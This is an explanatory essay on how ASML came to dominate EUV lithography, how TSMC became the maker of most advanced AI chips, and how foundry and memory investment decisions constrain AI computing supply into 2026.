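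Buying SVG made ASML the largest lithography company and the only established lithography firm in EUV LLC. It also gave ASML a better chance of winning Intel's orders, since Intel had long bought from SVG. If the sale had been blocked, SVG might have survived as an American competitor for a few years, but it would still have needed someone to pay for a machine that even its biggest customer doubted it could build.

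### Water instead of a new wavelength

While EUV was still in the laboratory, the industry needed to improve its 193 nm machines. The expected solution was 157 nm light, which Nikon developed. Ordinary lens glass absorbs this light, so Nikon had to make lenses from calcium fluoride, an expensive crystal that cracks easily.

Burn Lin, a researcher at TSMC, advised ASML to keep the 193 nm light and put water between the lens and the wafer. This is immersion lithography. Light has a shorter wavelength in water than in air, by a factor of about 1.44, so 193 nm light behaves as if its wavelength were

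193 / 1.44 ≈ 134 nm

which is shorter than the 157 nm that Nikon was struggling to use. ASML could get this gain without replacing the light source or making its lenses from a difficult new material.

The timetable for 157 nm lithography was tight. At an industry meeting covered in Semiconductor Digest's *Will lithography keep up with demand?*, Intel's Yan Borodofsky warned that the technology had to be ready for production in 2004, while Nikon and Canon were promising 2005. In 2003, forecasters still expected chipmakers to adopt 157 nm in 2007 and EUV in 2009, according to SemiWiki.

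In 2005 Nikon abandoned its 157 nm project and stopped trying to commercialise electron projection. ASML had 53% of the lithography market that year. Its machines had two wafer tables, so they could measure one wafer while exposing another, and ASML could charge about $55 million for a machine when Nikon's equivalent sold for $30 million. Lin's advice therefore gave ASML much of the income that it later spent on EUV. It also made EUV less urgent, because chipmakers could keep using DUV for much longer than they had expected.

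### Fifteen years of missed dates

In 2003 Intel planned to start pilot production with EUV in 2007–08, according to Halfhill (2003). By the 2005 conference of SPIE, the optics society, Intel had moved the plan to a later generation of chips, the 32 nm node. Other speakers there thought EUV production would never happen, and one predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with the technology. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended its advanced lithography programme that year, after spending an estimated $1 billion over 14 years.

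Fabian Pease, an electron-beam pioneer, gave the most careful version of the argument in *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it* (2005). He pointed out that electron beams and X-rays had offered better resolution than light for decades and still failed to replace it. He concluded that a new technology has to be ten times better than the old one, and he called it "irrational" to pursue EUV when it performed worse than DUV. He expected nothing to displace optical lithography within ten years, and he was right, since the first products made with EUV appeared in 2019. But he mistakenly treated EUV's poor performance in 2005 as a reason to stop improving it.

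Doubts about EUV continued. In 2007 executives giving the main addresses at SPIE's lithography conference gave EUV no near-term role, Korczynski reported. After the EUV team presented its targets at another meeting, IBM's Kit Ausschnitt told them they didn't "have any of that stuff", according to Semiconductor Digest's *Lithography’s future*. IEEE Spectrum's *I believe in EUVL I do I do* recounts that Chris Mack, a lithography expert, bet his Lotus sports car that nobody would submit a paper on EUV to the 2011 conference. He was wrong, but people polled at a session there still rated EUV the new chip technology most likely not to be adopted, ElectroIQ (2011) reported.

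Much of the trouble came from the light source. EUV LLC had compared six possible designs and at first ranked the one that now works, a laser fired at tin, last. Cymer, the American company developing it for ASML, had only just passed 10 watts by 2013. Production needed about 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers an hour. If speed rises in proportion to power, 10 watts would have exposed about five wafers an hour. On the same assumptions as before, the purchase price alone would have come to almost $700 per exposure instead of $27, so at that stage EUV was failing the test that had eliminated its rivals.

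### Nikon leaves and the customers pay

ASML shipped its first two EUV prototypes in 2006, to research centres in Belgium and New York State. Nikon was still competing. Intel had bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003, partly to keep the company committed to EUV, and in 2007 Nikon said it would soon ship two machines of its own. Canon had given up on EUV by 2009. Nikon stopped developing EUV systems in 2011, according to VerWey. Works in Progress cites Nikon's 2013 annual report, in which the company conceded that progress had not gone to plan. Both dates could be right if Nikon stopped the work first and acknowledged it publicly later.

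Cost was a large part of the reason ASML became the only maker of EUV machines. In 2001 toolmakers expected to sell an EUV machine for $15–20 million, but by 2010 the price had reached $120 million and the machine still wasn't ready for production. Nikon and Canon had capable engineers but would not keep spending at that rate, according to the book *Focus: The ASML Way*, as quoted on steve.blog (2026). Nikon had less to spend because it had lost much of its market to ASML's immersion machines. Another explanation, from the Japanese economist Chuma, is that the Japanese firms' organisations could not cope with how complex the machines had become.

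ASML was also short of money. In 2012 it asked its three biggest customers to help pay for EUV, and together they bought 23% of the company (Intel 15%, TSMC 5% and Samsung 3%). Intel contributed €3.3 billion according to the book and $4 billion according to VerWey, which is about the same amount at that year's exchange rate. VerWey also reports $1 billion each from TSMC and Samsung.

The customers could have refused to fund ASML, but they would then have had to print their finest layers with more and more DUV exposures. With Nikon gone, they had no other company to fund. ASML might have continued without their money, but probably more slowly.

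ASML offered $2.5 billion for Cymer in late 2012 and completed the purchase in 2013. The book describes the customers' investment as a way to finance this deal, Hofman describes it as support for research, and Works in Progress says it was both. Owning Cymer let ASML put far more money into the light source. Engineers from ASML and TSMC then worked together in the factory until a machine could process 500 wafers a day, or about 21 an hour, for a month.

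People involved in EUV disagree about when it succeeded. *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips*, an interview published by the laser maker TRUMPF, dates the turning point to 2016, when the machines met customers' productivity targets. Benschop chose 2018, when chipmakers began to invest heavily. In 2019 Samsung released the first phones with chips made using EUV. Benschop, who had once forecast volume production for 2006, held one up at a workshop and admitted that he was 13 years late. Intel, which had done the most to keep the research going, did not use EUV in production until 2023.

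### Political choices and physical limits

Politics and individual decisions shaped much of this history. Philips nearly closed ASML, Intel saved the American research, and the US government let ASML, but not its Japanese competitors, into EUV LLC. A former head of the consortium later wrote that the ban on licensing to Japan had prevented "a robust competitive environment" for EUV.

However, the ban alone does not seem enough to explain ASML's monopoly. Nikon and Canon had a government-backed programme at home, and Japanese researchers reported a prototype in 2002. A two-year head start in 2000 is also short compared with the 19 years that followed. EUV LLC closed in 2004 without a light source bright enough for production, so Nikon would still have faced the most expensive part of the work even as a member. Nikon's losses to immersion lithography probably did more damage, because they left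 it with less money when costs rose. The ban could still have had an indirect effect. With access to the American research, Nikon might have dropped electron projection several years earlier and put that effort into EUV.

These choices mattered less if physics and cost ruled out every method except EUV for printing much finer lines at an acceptable speed. The only open question would then have been which company would sell the machines. The history of the rival methods supports this view, since IBM, NTT, Bell Labs, Canon and Nikon worked on them in different countries and for different reasons, and none got them into mass production of chips.

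But comparing EUV with its rivals is not entirely fair. By some estimates, the industry had spent more than $20 billion on EUV by 2014, far more than IBM had spent on X-rays. ASML's entry into EUV LLC in 1999 also drew interest away from the other methods, much as an early lead does in Arthur's model of competing technologies. Nobody knows how far electron projection would have got with $20 billion, but it had a lot to overcome, since electron beams print more slowly as they get finer, while the main problem with EUV was that its light was too dim.

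Physical limits made EUV the best new method available, but they didn't guarantee that anyone would pay to finish it. Chipmakers used DUV for every product until 2019 and could have relied on it for longer if ASML had run out of money.

A monopoly or near-monopoly was likely once the cost became clear, since two companies would have had to split a market of a few dozen machines a year. It was much less certain that ASML would hold it. That would have seemed absurd in 1988, and Nikon was still a plausible winner in 1999. SVG was a weaker alternative, since even Intel doubted it. By 2005 ASML was the clear favourite, and after Nikon left in 2011 it had no competitor. If ASML had failed before about 2005, the most likely results would have been a Japanese supplier of EUV machines, probably Nikon, or a longer wait for EUV.

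## How TSMC came to make most advanced AI chips

In 1987, a year before it almost closed ASML, Philips took a 27.5% stake in TSMC, which was also young and losing money. TSMC's technology was about two generations behind the leaders', and few of the customers it hoped for existed yet. It now makes almost all leading AI chips because of a series of decisions, most of which had nothing to do with AI. At several points another company, not always one in Taiwan, could have taken its place.

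### Taiwan buys a chip technology

In February 1974, seven men met for breakfast at a soy-milk shop in Taipei to plan a Taiwanese chip industry. Pan Wen-yuan, a research director at the American electronics company RCA, told the economics minister, Sun Yun-suan, that it would take $10 million and four years, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan became top chip manufacturer with US help. Can it stay there?* Sun agreed. The Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), which Sun had helped create in 1973, signed a licence with RCA in March 1976, according to the IT History Society's *Chintay Shih*.

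RCA trained about 30 of ITRI's engineers while ITRI built a demonstration plant in Taiwan. One of the trainees, Robert Tsao, who later ran the chipmaker UMC, described the project in the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011). ITRI had looked at 14 companies and picked RCA for its CMOS circuits, which use little power. RCA would guarantee the plant's yields only if ITRI bought the same machines RCA used, but Taiwanese law required public bidding for such a large purchase. Tsao got around the law by having a state trading agency in New York specify the brand, and then spent almost a year under investigation. The plant reportedly reached yields of 70–80%, compared with the 17% RCA had promised. Tsao attributed this to newer machines, a low target, and engineers with Princeton doctorates doing factory work.

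The plant made chips well, but the chips were outdated. TSMC's founder said in SEMI's *Oral History Interview Morris Chang* that RCA's technology was already a generation behind the leaders when ITRI bought it. By 1987 ITRI had fallen two and a half generations behind.

ITRI spun off UMC in 1980. UMC designed, made and packaged its own chips because nobody else in Taiwan could, as one of its vice presidents explains in AmCham Taiwan's *Inside Taiwan’s First Semiconductor Company* (2025). It soon depended on a chip for dialling telephones. Taiwan's telephone exports rose from 4 million to 24 million in 1983, then fell to 6 million, and UMC's factory stood idle for nearly half a year. Tsao concluded that a chip factory should make many products for many customers.

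### Two men with the same idea

Morris Chang had run the worldwide chip business of Texas Instruments (TI) until the company moved him to its struggling consumer division and then to a staff job. He concluded that he would never become chief executive, and left. After about a year at another American company, General Instrument, he moved to Taiwan in 1985 to become president of ITRI, at much lower pay.

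A few weeks later K.T. Li, a government minister, asked Chang to plan a new chip company and gave him about four days. Chang found that Taiwan was weak in research, circuit design, sales and patents, and that its only potential strength was manufacturing. A company that made only other firms' designs could do without the rest, so he called it the "least evil choice".

If TI had promoted Chang, he would probably have stayed in Texas, but TSMC would not necessarily have started there. He thought of a foundry because Taiwan lacked capabilities that TI already had.

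The plan's obvious weakness was that established chipmakers would send a foundry only the orders they had no room for, or products that were losing money. Chang hoped instead for customers like the designers he had seen at TI and General Instrument, who gave up on starting their own companies because they couldn't afford a fab. In the 1980s, according to SemiWiki, starting a chip company cost $50–100 million with manufacturing and $5–10 million without. A few of these "fabless" companies already existed, but they mostly bought their chips from Japanese manufacturers, which had better technology and had earned their trust.

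Tsao gives a different account of the idea's origin. He says he proposed a pure foundry to the government in 1984, and that Li told him to consult Chang, who was still in New York. The two had dinner, and afterwards, according to Tsao, Chang wrote to Li that the plan was unworkable and that only memory chips could succeed in Taiwan. Tsao has accused Chang of stealing the idea, as Business Next recounts. But Tsao is a rival with a grievance, and Chang told SEMI that he had drawn on the writings of Carver Mead, an American researcher who argued that chip design could be separated from manufacturing.

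If Tsao is even roughly right, Taiwan had somebody ready to start a foundry before Chang arrived. Tsao suggested a new company because UMC would have had to ask its competitors to hand over their designs. Singapore was another possible location. According to the design-software company Cadence, it announced its own foundry, Chartered Semiconductor, very soon after TSMC started. TSMC's managers saw Chartered as an imitator, so its founding doesn't show that Singapore would have had the idea without TSMC's example. But somebody would probably have started a foundry by the mid-1990s, because fabless companies needed a supplier that didn't compete with them.

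### State money and a slow start

Taiwan's government supplied 48% of TSMC's starting capital on the condition that Chang find a foreign chip company as a partner, according to the historian Chris Miller's *Chip War*. The government also pressed wealthy Taiwanese to invest. Philips was the only large company willing to invest. If Philips had refused, TSMC could have been delayed or smaller, but the government had already paid for the most expensive part.

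TSMC's first factory was a second ITRI demonstration plant. Tsao, of TSMC's competitor UMC, says that the plant had taken five years and $100 million to build, and that TSMC rented it for $2 million while receiving $7 million in subsidies. He complains that UMC had to give the government 15% of its shares in return for ITRI's technology.

In its first few years, TSMC got most of its business from big chipmakers' leftover orders, and it lost money in 1987 and 1990. Then the fabless companies Chang had hoped to serve began to appear in large numbers. TSMC's revenue passed $1 billion in 1995, and by 2007 the fabless industry was selling $50 billion of chips a year, according to the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang* (2007).

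Nvidia was one of these customers. In 1997 it had 50 or 60 employees and was close to bankruptcy, and TSMC's office in San Jose had ignored its enquiries. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote directly to Chang, who phoned him the following week, as Chang recalled in Acquired's *TSMC Founder Morris Chang* (2025). Within two or three years Nvidia was among TSMC's five largest customers.

UMC began turning itself into a foundry only in 1995. It set up joint ventures with a dozen design companies, all TSMC customers. Tsao says TSMC told the companies to sign long-term contracts or lose TSMC's service at once. He blames UMC's smaller market share on its eight-year delay and on customers' tendency to stay with a foundry they know.

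### A lucky choice of insulator

UMC still had a chance to overtake TSMC around 2000, when chipmakers were changing how they wired their chips. At the 0.13-micron (130 nm) node, they replaced aluminium wires with copper, which conducts better. They also wanted a new insulator between the wires, called a low-k material, that would store less electric charge and so let signals travel faster.

IBM had worked on copper for more than ten years. In January 2000 UMC joined IBM and the German chipmaker Infineon to develop the new process. *IBM, Infineon, UMC Gang Up on 0.13* (Diefendorff, 2000) reported that UMC may have paid as much as $250 million to take part. Chang said that IBM had approached TSMC first, but that TSMC found the price too high and preferred to control its own technology. IBM denied that it had seriously considered TSMC.

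It was unclear from the companies' announcements whether TSMC or UMC was ahead. TSMC (1999) claimed to be the first pure-play foundry to offer copper wiring commercially, although UMC was also shipping chips with it. In November 2000, UMC (2000) and its partners said they had started building chips with the most advanced 0.13-micron foundry process available.

TSMC became the first company to ship chips with both copper and a low-k insulator because of the insulator it chose, according to its former research head in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022). IBM's group chose SiLK, which engineers spread over the wafer as a liquid and which later turned out to be unreliable. Chiang refused to use a liquid insulator because TSMC had used a different one a generation earlier that passed every test and then failed in mass production. His team had worked through Christmas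 and Chinese New Year to replace it. He chose Black Diamond, a film deposited from gas.

Chiang called this "very, very lucky". TSMC might well have used SiLK too if it had paid IBM's price or if its earlier insulator had worked. Chiang is describing his own success, but Semiconductor Digest also called this generation a turning point for the foundries. Design & Reuse reported that TSMC later claimed several times the revenue of its nearest foundry competitor at 0.13 microns and below.

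TSMC also developed its processes faster than other companies. Chiang estimated that a new generation took about six rounds of making test wafers, measuring them and adjusting the process. Other companies needed four months a round, or two years in total. TSMC needed two to three months a round, or 12 to 18 months in total, because its research engineers worked in three shifts, so work on the test wafers continued overnight.

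UMC would have gained most from a failure at TSMC. Both companies had their headquarters in the same science park in Hsinchu, so the choice of insulator probably had more effect on which foundry led the industry than on where the leading foundry was based.

### Chang takes his job back

Chang stepped down as chief executive in 2005 and stayed on as chairman. During the financial crisis his successor, Rick Tsai, dismissed 600 to 700 people for poor performance, and more than a hundred protesters gathered outside Chang's home. TSMC was also struggling with low yields at 40 nm. Nvidia, perhaps the biggest customer for that node, wanted compensation, and Tsai had offered it nothing.

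Chang became TSMC's chief executive again in 2009. He went to Huang's house, offered him more than $100 million to settle TSMC's dispute with Nvidia, and gave him 48 hours to decide. Huang accepted. If the dispute had lasted long, Nvidia could have moved some of its orders to another foundry, although none had an obviously better process.

Chang then fixed research spending at 8% of revenue, or about $1 billion on 2010 revenue of $13 billion. The share had been 6 or 7%, and the research director had bargained over it every year. Chang also raised capital spending from $2–2.5 billion a year to almost $6 billion, mainly for the 28 nm node, which his engineers expected to be unusually successful. When several directors objected, he told them that he was responsible for running the company and they had to let him go ahead.

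Smartphones then created huge demand for 28 nm chips. Chang admits he hadn't foreseen how big the smartphone market would become. Of all TSMC's decisions, tripling investment probably depended most on him. Tsai had responded to the same downturn by cutting staff, and the board would hardly have approved the increase without being pushed.

### Apple leaves Samsung

In the 2000s, Steve Jobs asked Intel, Apple's first choice, to make the iPhone's processor. Intel's chief executive declined because he expected low volumes and mediocre margins, as Miller recounts in the Carnegie Council's *Chip War* (2023). Samsung made the chip instead, but Apple looked for another manufacturer after Samsung began selling phones that competed with the iPhone.

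In 2010 Jeff Williams, an Apple executive, came to dinner at Chang's home in Taipei. He wanted TSMC to make Apple's chips at 20 nm. TSMC had been planning to go straight from 28 to 16 nm, and it didn't have enough researchers to develop both nodes at once. The 40% gross margin Williams offered was also below the 45% TSMC was earning and the 50% it was trying to reach.

TSMC took the work anyway. It committed $10 billion to the new capacity and borrowed to pay for it, according to *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Apple had even suggested that TSMC cut its dividend.

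Apple considered using GlobalFoundries or building its own fabs, and it talked to Intel again. Kundojjala and colleagues say that Intel's chief executive turned Apple down over margins. But they also report Chang's recollection that Apple's Tim Cook told him Intel didn't know how to be a foundry, which suggests that Apple rejected Intel. Both accounts could be true if neither company wanted the deal very much.

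TSMC made the main processor for Apple's iPhone in 2014, but Samsung won more than 60% of the orders for the next one. TSMC became the only supplier in 2016. Chiang credits InFO, TSMC's thin, cheap packaging for the processor, which outperformed Samsung's.

Apple's spending at TSMC grew from $2 billion in 2014 to $24 billion in 2025. At every new node since 20 nm, Apple has bought more than half of the early output. TSMC could therefore build fabs knowing it would fill them, and improve its yields on Apple's chips before most other customers arrived.

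Kundojjala and colleagues think that if Apple had chosen Intel in 2014, TSMC would probably not have come close to its present dominance. They put the value to Intel at more than $15 billion a year, but this must refer to later years, since Apple spent only $2 billion at TSMC in 2014. Intel would also have had to deliver on time and accept Apple's demands. Samsung, by contrast, was already making iPhone chips in volume. If it hadn't sold phones of its own, Apple might have had little reason to leave.

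Unlike in 2000, none of the alternatives was Taiwanese, because UMC had fallen too far behind to compete for the order.

### Intel slips and GlobalFoundries stops

TSMC did not yet have the best technology when it won Apple's business. Chiang, who ran its research until 2013, says Intel's transistors were always better, even when TSMC was first to announce a node with the same name. He started a project to catch up with Intel, but it failed.

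Intel then fell behind through its own delays. It had planned to produce 10 nm chips in about 2016 but did not ship them in volume until 2019. It had tried to pack transistors much more densely than before while relying on multi-patterning with DUV machines, and its yields were poor. TSMC had begun making its comparable 7 nm chips in volume in 2018.

Chiang explains TSMC's success by saying, "We didn't make any major mistake." He also points to Intel's practice of copying each process exactly from the research line to its factories, which reduced the risk of failure but made Intel slow to adopt better equipment. Intel could afford to be slow because a wafer of its processors sold for around $20,000, while TSMC got about $4,000 for a wafer and had to keep cutting costs.

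Intel lost the technical lead because of its delays, but it had never had Nvidia's orders. Intel used its fabs mostly for its own processors and competed with many of the companies that a foundry would need as customers. Without the delays, Intel would have been a stronger competitor in processors, but it would not necessarily have become a foundry for AI chips.

GlobalFoundries was better placed to become one, since it existed to make chips for other companies. AMD had created it in 2009 by spinning off its fabs, with money from Abu Dhabi. It later took over Chartered and IBM's chip factories, so it ended up owning much of TSMC's former competition. It was developing a 7 nm process in New York State but abandoned it in August 2018.

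GlobalFoundries was probably too small to stay at the leading edge. Chiang estimates that doing so takes a research budget of about $2 billion, and revenue of about $40 billion to support it. The same budget would take a fifth of the revenue of a $10 billion company, and GlobalFoundries had less revenue than that. Small manufacturers also pay perhaps 15–20% more for the same machines. Abu Dhabi could have gone on covering the losses, but GlobalFoundries had no customer like Apple to fill a new fab. Even AMD had already sent its first 7 nm designs to TSMC.

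### How the AI chip designers ended up at TSMC

Nvidia was already using TSMC for graphics chips when researchers discovered how well those chips could train neural networks, so it never made a single choice to have TSMC build its AI chips. It also hired IBM to make some of its graphics chips in 2003, and in 2020 it had Samsung make most of a new generation of gaming chips while TSMC made the A100, the data-centre version. It moved its gaming chips back to TSMC in the next generation.

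CoWoS, the packaging that joins Nvidia's processors to their memory, came from a project that almost failed. When Chiang returned to TSMC in 2009, he told Chang that graphics processors were losing speed and wasting power because their memory was too far away. He proposed a way to put the processors and memory side by side, and Chang immediately approved 400 engineers and $100 million of equipment.

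Nvidia turned CoWoS down because it didn't want to risk a new technology and because TSMC wanted a 30% margin when ordinary packaging companies accepted 5%. The only customer was Xilinx, which ordered 50 wafers a month, and Chiang says he became a joke inside the company. Then a Qualcomm executive told Chiang over dinner that he would pay no more than one cent per square millimetre, when CoWoS cost seven. Chiang's team developed a simpler version for one cent, and this became InFO, the packaging that helped TSMC win Apple as a customer.

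A company that judged projects by their first few years would have cancelled CoWoS. Nvidia adopted it in 2016 for its P100 data-centre processor. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, TSMC's CoWoS capacity was at least 1,300 times Xilinx's order. Chiang had designed CoWoS for graphics and did not foresee how much AI would increase demand for it.

Other designers followed different routes to the same foundry:

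- Google introduced its first AI processor, the TPU, in 2015. It worked with Broadcom, a chip designer that had long used TSMC. Google used Samsung for its phone processors until 2025, so it was willing to buy elsewhere when the chip was less demanding.
- AMD's MI25, an AI processor from 2017, came from GlobalFoundries. Its successor, the MI60, came from TSMC a year later.
- Amazon's AI chips come from Annapurna Labs, a design company it bought in 2015, and TSMC manufactures them.
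- Intel uses TSMC for its own Gaudi AI processors, although it has some of the most advanced fabs in the world.

By the time demand for AI chips took off in 2023, TSMC had already paid for most of its advantage with revenue from smartphone chips. Designers who wanted the best available process and packaging in large quantities had little choice but to use TSMC. Samsung was the only other foundry with comparable nodes, and its yields at 3 nm were 30–40%, compared with more than 80% at TSMC, according to Kundojjala and colleagues.

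### Chang or Taiwan

Accounts of TSMC's rise differ on how much credit Chang deserves. *A new look at the microchip's midlife crisis*, a review of Miller's book in strategy+business, credits political and business foresight equally. *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance*, in Asterisk, emphasises ITRI, which licensed the technology and trained the engineers long before Chang arrived.

There is good evidence that Taiwan had advantages beyond one founder. When Chiang worked at Hewlett-Packard (HP), his colleagues visited TSMC, counted its lithography machines and found that TSMC got more wafers from each machine than HP did, a gap of about 50%. Around 1999, when TSMC's American fab, WaferTech, was performing badly, TSMC gave 20 staff in Taiwan three weeks to prepare for a two-year posting at the fab, and they turned it around. Miller adds that Taiwan's tax system strongly favoured heavy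 investment in fabs. He thinks cheap labour mattered less, because machines account for around 70% of an advanced fab's lifetime cost.

Taiwanese companies also used shares to bring experienced engineers home. UMC began paying bonuses in shares in 1985, and Tsao says other Taiwanese companies copied it. Chiang, who had lived in the United States for almost 30 years, at first refused TSMC's offer. He changed his mind when he worked out that the shares he would get on joining were worth more than all the salary he would earn at HP until he was 65.

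UMC had most of the same advantages as TSMC but still fell behind. It drew on the same pool of engineers, came out of the same parent institute and was founded seven years earlier. This suggests that Taiwan's policies and workforce were not enough to produce a leader at the newest nodes. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two companies competed for the same customers in a business where an early lead tends to grow. UMC may have fallen behind because TSMC got ahead, and without TSMC it might have won many of those orders and become much stronger.

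Chartered is a better test of what state support could achieve. It had the backing of Singapore's government and entered the business years before UMC converted, but it never became a leader. That makes it harder to believe that any well-run Asian state could have produced a TSMC. Chartered's case doesn't show whether Singapore lacked Taiwan's engineers or someone like Chang.

A large foundry in Taiwan therefore seems likely even without Chang, given ITRI's plant, its engineers and Tsao's ambitions. World leadership was much less certain, because it depended on TSMC investing heavily in 2010, Apple distrusting Samsung, and Intel running into difficulties a few years later. Until about 2000, Taiwan had two companies that might have led the foundry business, so if one had failed, the other could still have done so. By the time Apple was choosing a manufacturer, Taiwan had only TSMC, and an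 Apple contract with Intel or a lasting one with Samsung could have moved the centre of advanced chipmaking to the United States or South Korea.

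## How chipmakers' investment sets the supply of AI computing power

TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips, so its budget for new fabs and machines limits how many chips anyone can buy, even when no war or earthquake disrupts production. It has to set that budget years before the chips exist. ASML and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also have to invest years ahead, so the supply of compute in 2026 largely reflects how much demand a handful of firms expected in 2023 and 2024.

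### From a decision to a chip

TSMC needs five to seven years to develop a new process node, build the capacity and reach full output, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*. Adding a fab for an existing node still takes two to three years. A data centre takes less than a year, and Amazon has built some in eight months, according to Dylan Patel, founder of the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, in the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Cloud companies can therefore decide to expand and finish building data centres long before TSMC can add capacity in response.

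A fab can take many months to start production after its building is finished. TSMC had finished the structure of its second Arizona fab by October 2026 but was still installing machines, and it expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a report on that month's earnings call. ASML assembles and tests each EUV machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, and rebuilds and tests it again, which takes many months. Once a fab is running, its first wafers take roughly another six to ten months to become finished AI products.

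In January 2026 Wei said that the year's investment would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027. The investment was meant to raise supply in 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC has to get more out of its existing fabs, so it is converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm work and moving some steps to fabs with spare capacity. These measures have limits. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*).

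### Why TSMC held back

Ben Thompson called TSMC a brake on the growth of AI in *TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 article in his technology business newsletter, Stratechery. The big cloud companies began spending far more on data centres soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But TSMC's capital spending, which pays for buildings and machines, fell in 2023 and again in 2024, to about $30 billion, before rising to $41 billion in 2025. By late 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were all telling investors that they could use or sell more computing power than they had. Thompson argued that TSMC's lower spending in 2023 and 2024 caused this shortage.

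Thompson thought TSMC was behaving rationally. Nearly all of a foundry's costs come from its fabs and machines, and it still has to pay them if orders stop, so TSMC takes most of the loss if it builds too much. If it builds too little, it misses some extra profit, but its customers miss sales that could be worth far more. Thompson concluded that the customers were bearing a risk that TSMC had declined to take.

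Wei admitted in January that he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real. In July he told analysts that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, if three chip designers each plan to win half the market, their orders add up to one and a half times what data centres will buy, even though none of them is lying. TSMC therefore checks its customers' progress on data centres, down to the buildings and racks, so that its chips don't end up in storage. It also favours steadier business. According to Patel, TSMC was keener to give Amazon capacity for its general-purpose processors than for its AI chips.

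Many of TSMC's customers were slow to see the demand too. Patel inferred from supply-chain data that Google sharply raised its orders in the third quarter of 2025, largely to supply the AI company Anthropic, and then asked for more. TSMC could offer it only about 5–10% extra for 2026. Nvidia had ordered much earlier and promised not to cancel.

Caution also builds up along the supply chain, because each company discounts the forecast it gets from its customer. If Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the mirror maker Zeiss each planned for 90% of what their own customer asked for, Zeiss would be preparing for only 66% of what the AI companies wanted.

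TSMC sounded much bolder by the second half of 2026. In July it raised its planned spending for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion and announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, without a fixed schedule. In October Wei said that TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way and didn't want to leave business to others. He was also discussing the use of Terafab, a giant chip factory planned by Elon Musk, on condition that TSMC ran it. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reported that people in the supply chain saw TSMC asserting its bargaining power more openly.

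TSMC's spending plans have changed less than its tone. In October the company raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its spending plan unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Based on its quarterly results and fourth-quarter forecast, 2026 revenue should be about $176 billion. The midpoint of its planned capital spending, $62 billion, is 35% of that, compared with about 34% in 2025. When Morris Chang raised capital spending to almost $6 billion in 2010, that was around 45% of revenue. TSMC is building much more than it did in 2024, but mainly because it is earning much more.

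Analysts expect TSMC's investment to keep rising. Their average forecast for 2027 is $75 billion, and the bank UBS expects $90 billion. Even at the average, TSMC would spend over a third more in 2026 and 2027 combined than in the previous three years.

### What ran short, and when

Inputs other than wafers have sometimes limited the supply of AI computing power. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, March 2024) argued that a shortage of data centre capacity was limiting AI more than a shortage of chips. Advanced packaging was also scarce around that time, but TSMC could expand it fairly quickly because packaging is much simpler than making the chips. According to trade estimates used by Epoch AI, TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its advanced packaging technology, grew almost fivefold, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years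 later.

Packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were the main limits on the supply of AI chips in 2025, when the four big designers took nearly all of both but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers. Epoch had to infer the number of chips from company revenues and guess at yields, but errors in those estimates are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

This is a problem for Thompson's account of 2025. If Nvidia had been able to get more packaging and memory, it could probably have outbid phone makers for wafers from existing fabs. TSMC was partly responsible for the packaging shortage, but its total capital spending is a poor guide to packaging supply, because only 10–20% of the 2026 budget goes to packaging, testing, mask making and similar work. Packaging can therefore grow quickly while the total stays flat. Because fabs take time to build, low spending in 2023 and 2024 should have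 had its main effect in 2026 and 2027.

Wafers ran short at around that time. In 2026 Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X were all moving to TSMC's 3 nm node. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI chips take just under 60% of the node's output in 2026 and could take 86% in 2027 (The Decoder, *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*). Epoch's 12% also covered the 5 nm family, so it is not directly comparable. Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm fabs were both running at full capacity by the second quarter of 2026.

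Phone chips now use most of the manufacturing capacity that could still shift to AI. SemiAnalysis estimates that moving a quarter of smartphone 3 nm wafers to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin processors. But TSMC can make this shift only once, and each extra processor still needs packaging and memory. In July Wei said that a shortage of packaging was limiting his customers' growth, and welcomed a competing packaging method called EMIB-T.

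Memory makers have been at least as cautious as TSMC. They lost money in 2023, when prices were low, and built hardly any new fabs for three or four years. AI demand then took about a year to show up in memory prices, and the companies took several more months to start building. Patel expects no significant new fabs before late 2027 or 2028. HBM also uses about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so each gigabyte made for AI displaces about three for phones and laptops. By March 2026 memory prices had tripled, which added about $100 to the cost of an iPhone's working memory.

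The memory makers are now catching up. ASML expects its sales of machines for memory to grow more than 75% in 2026, compared with more than 25% for advanced logic, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary of ASML's July earnings call.

### How many EUV machines a gigawatt needs

Memory and logic fabs both need EUV machines, and Patel thinks the supply of these machines will become the main limit on AI by 2028 or 2029. His estimate starts with a gigawatt of data centre capacity. The industry measures data centres by the electricity they use, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

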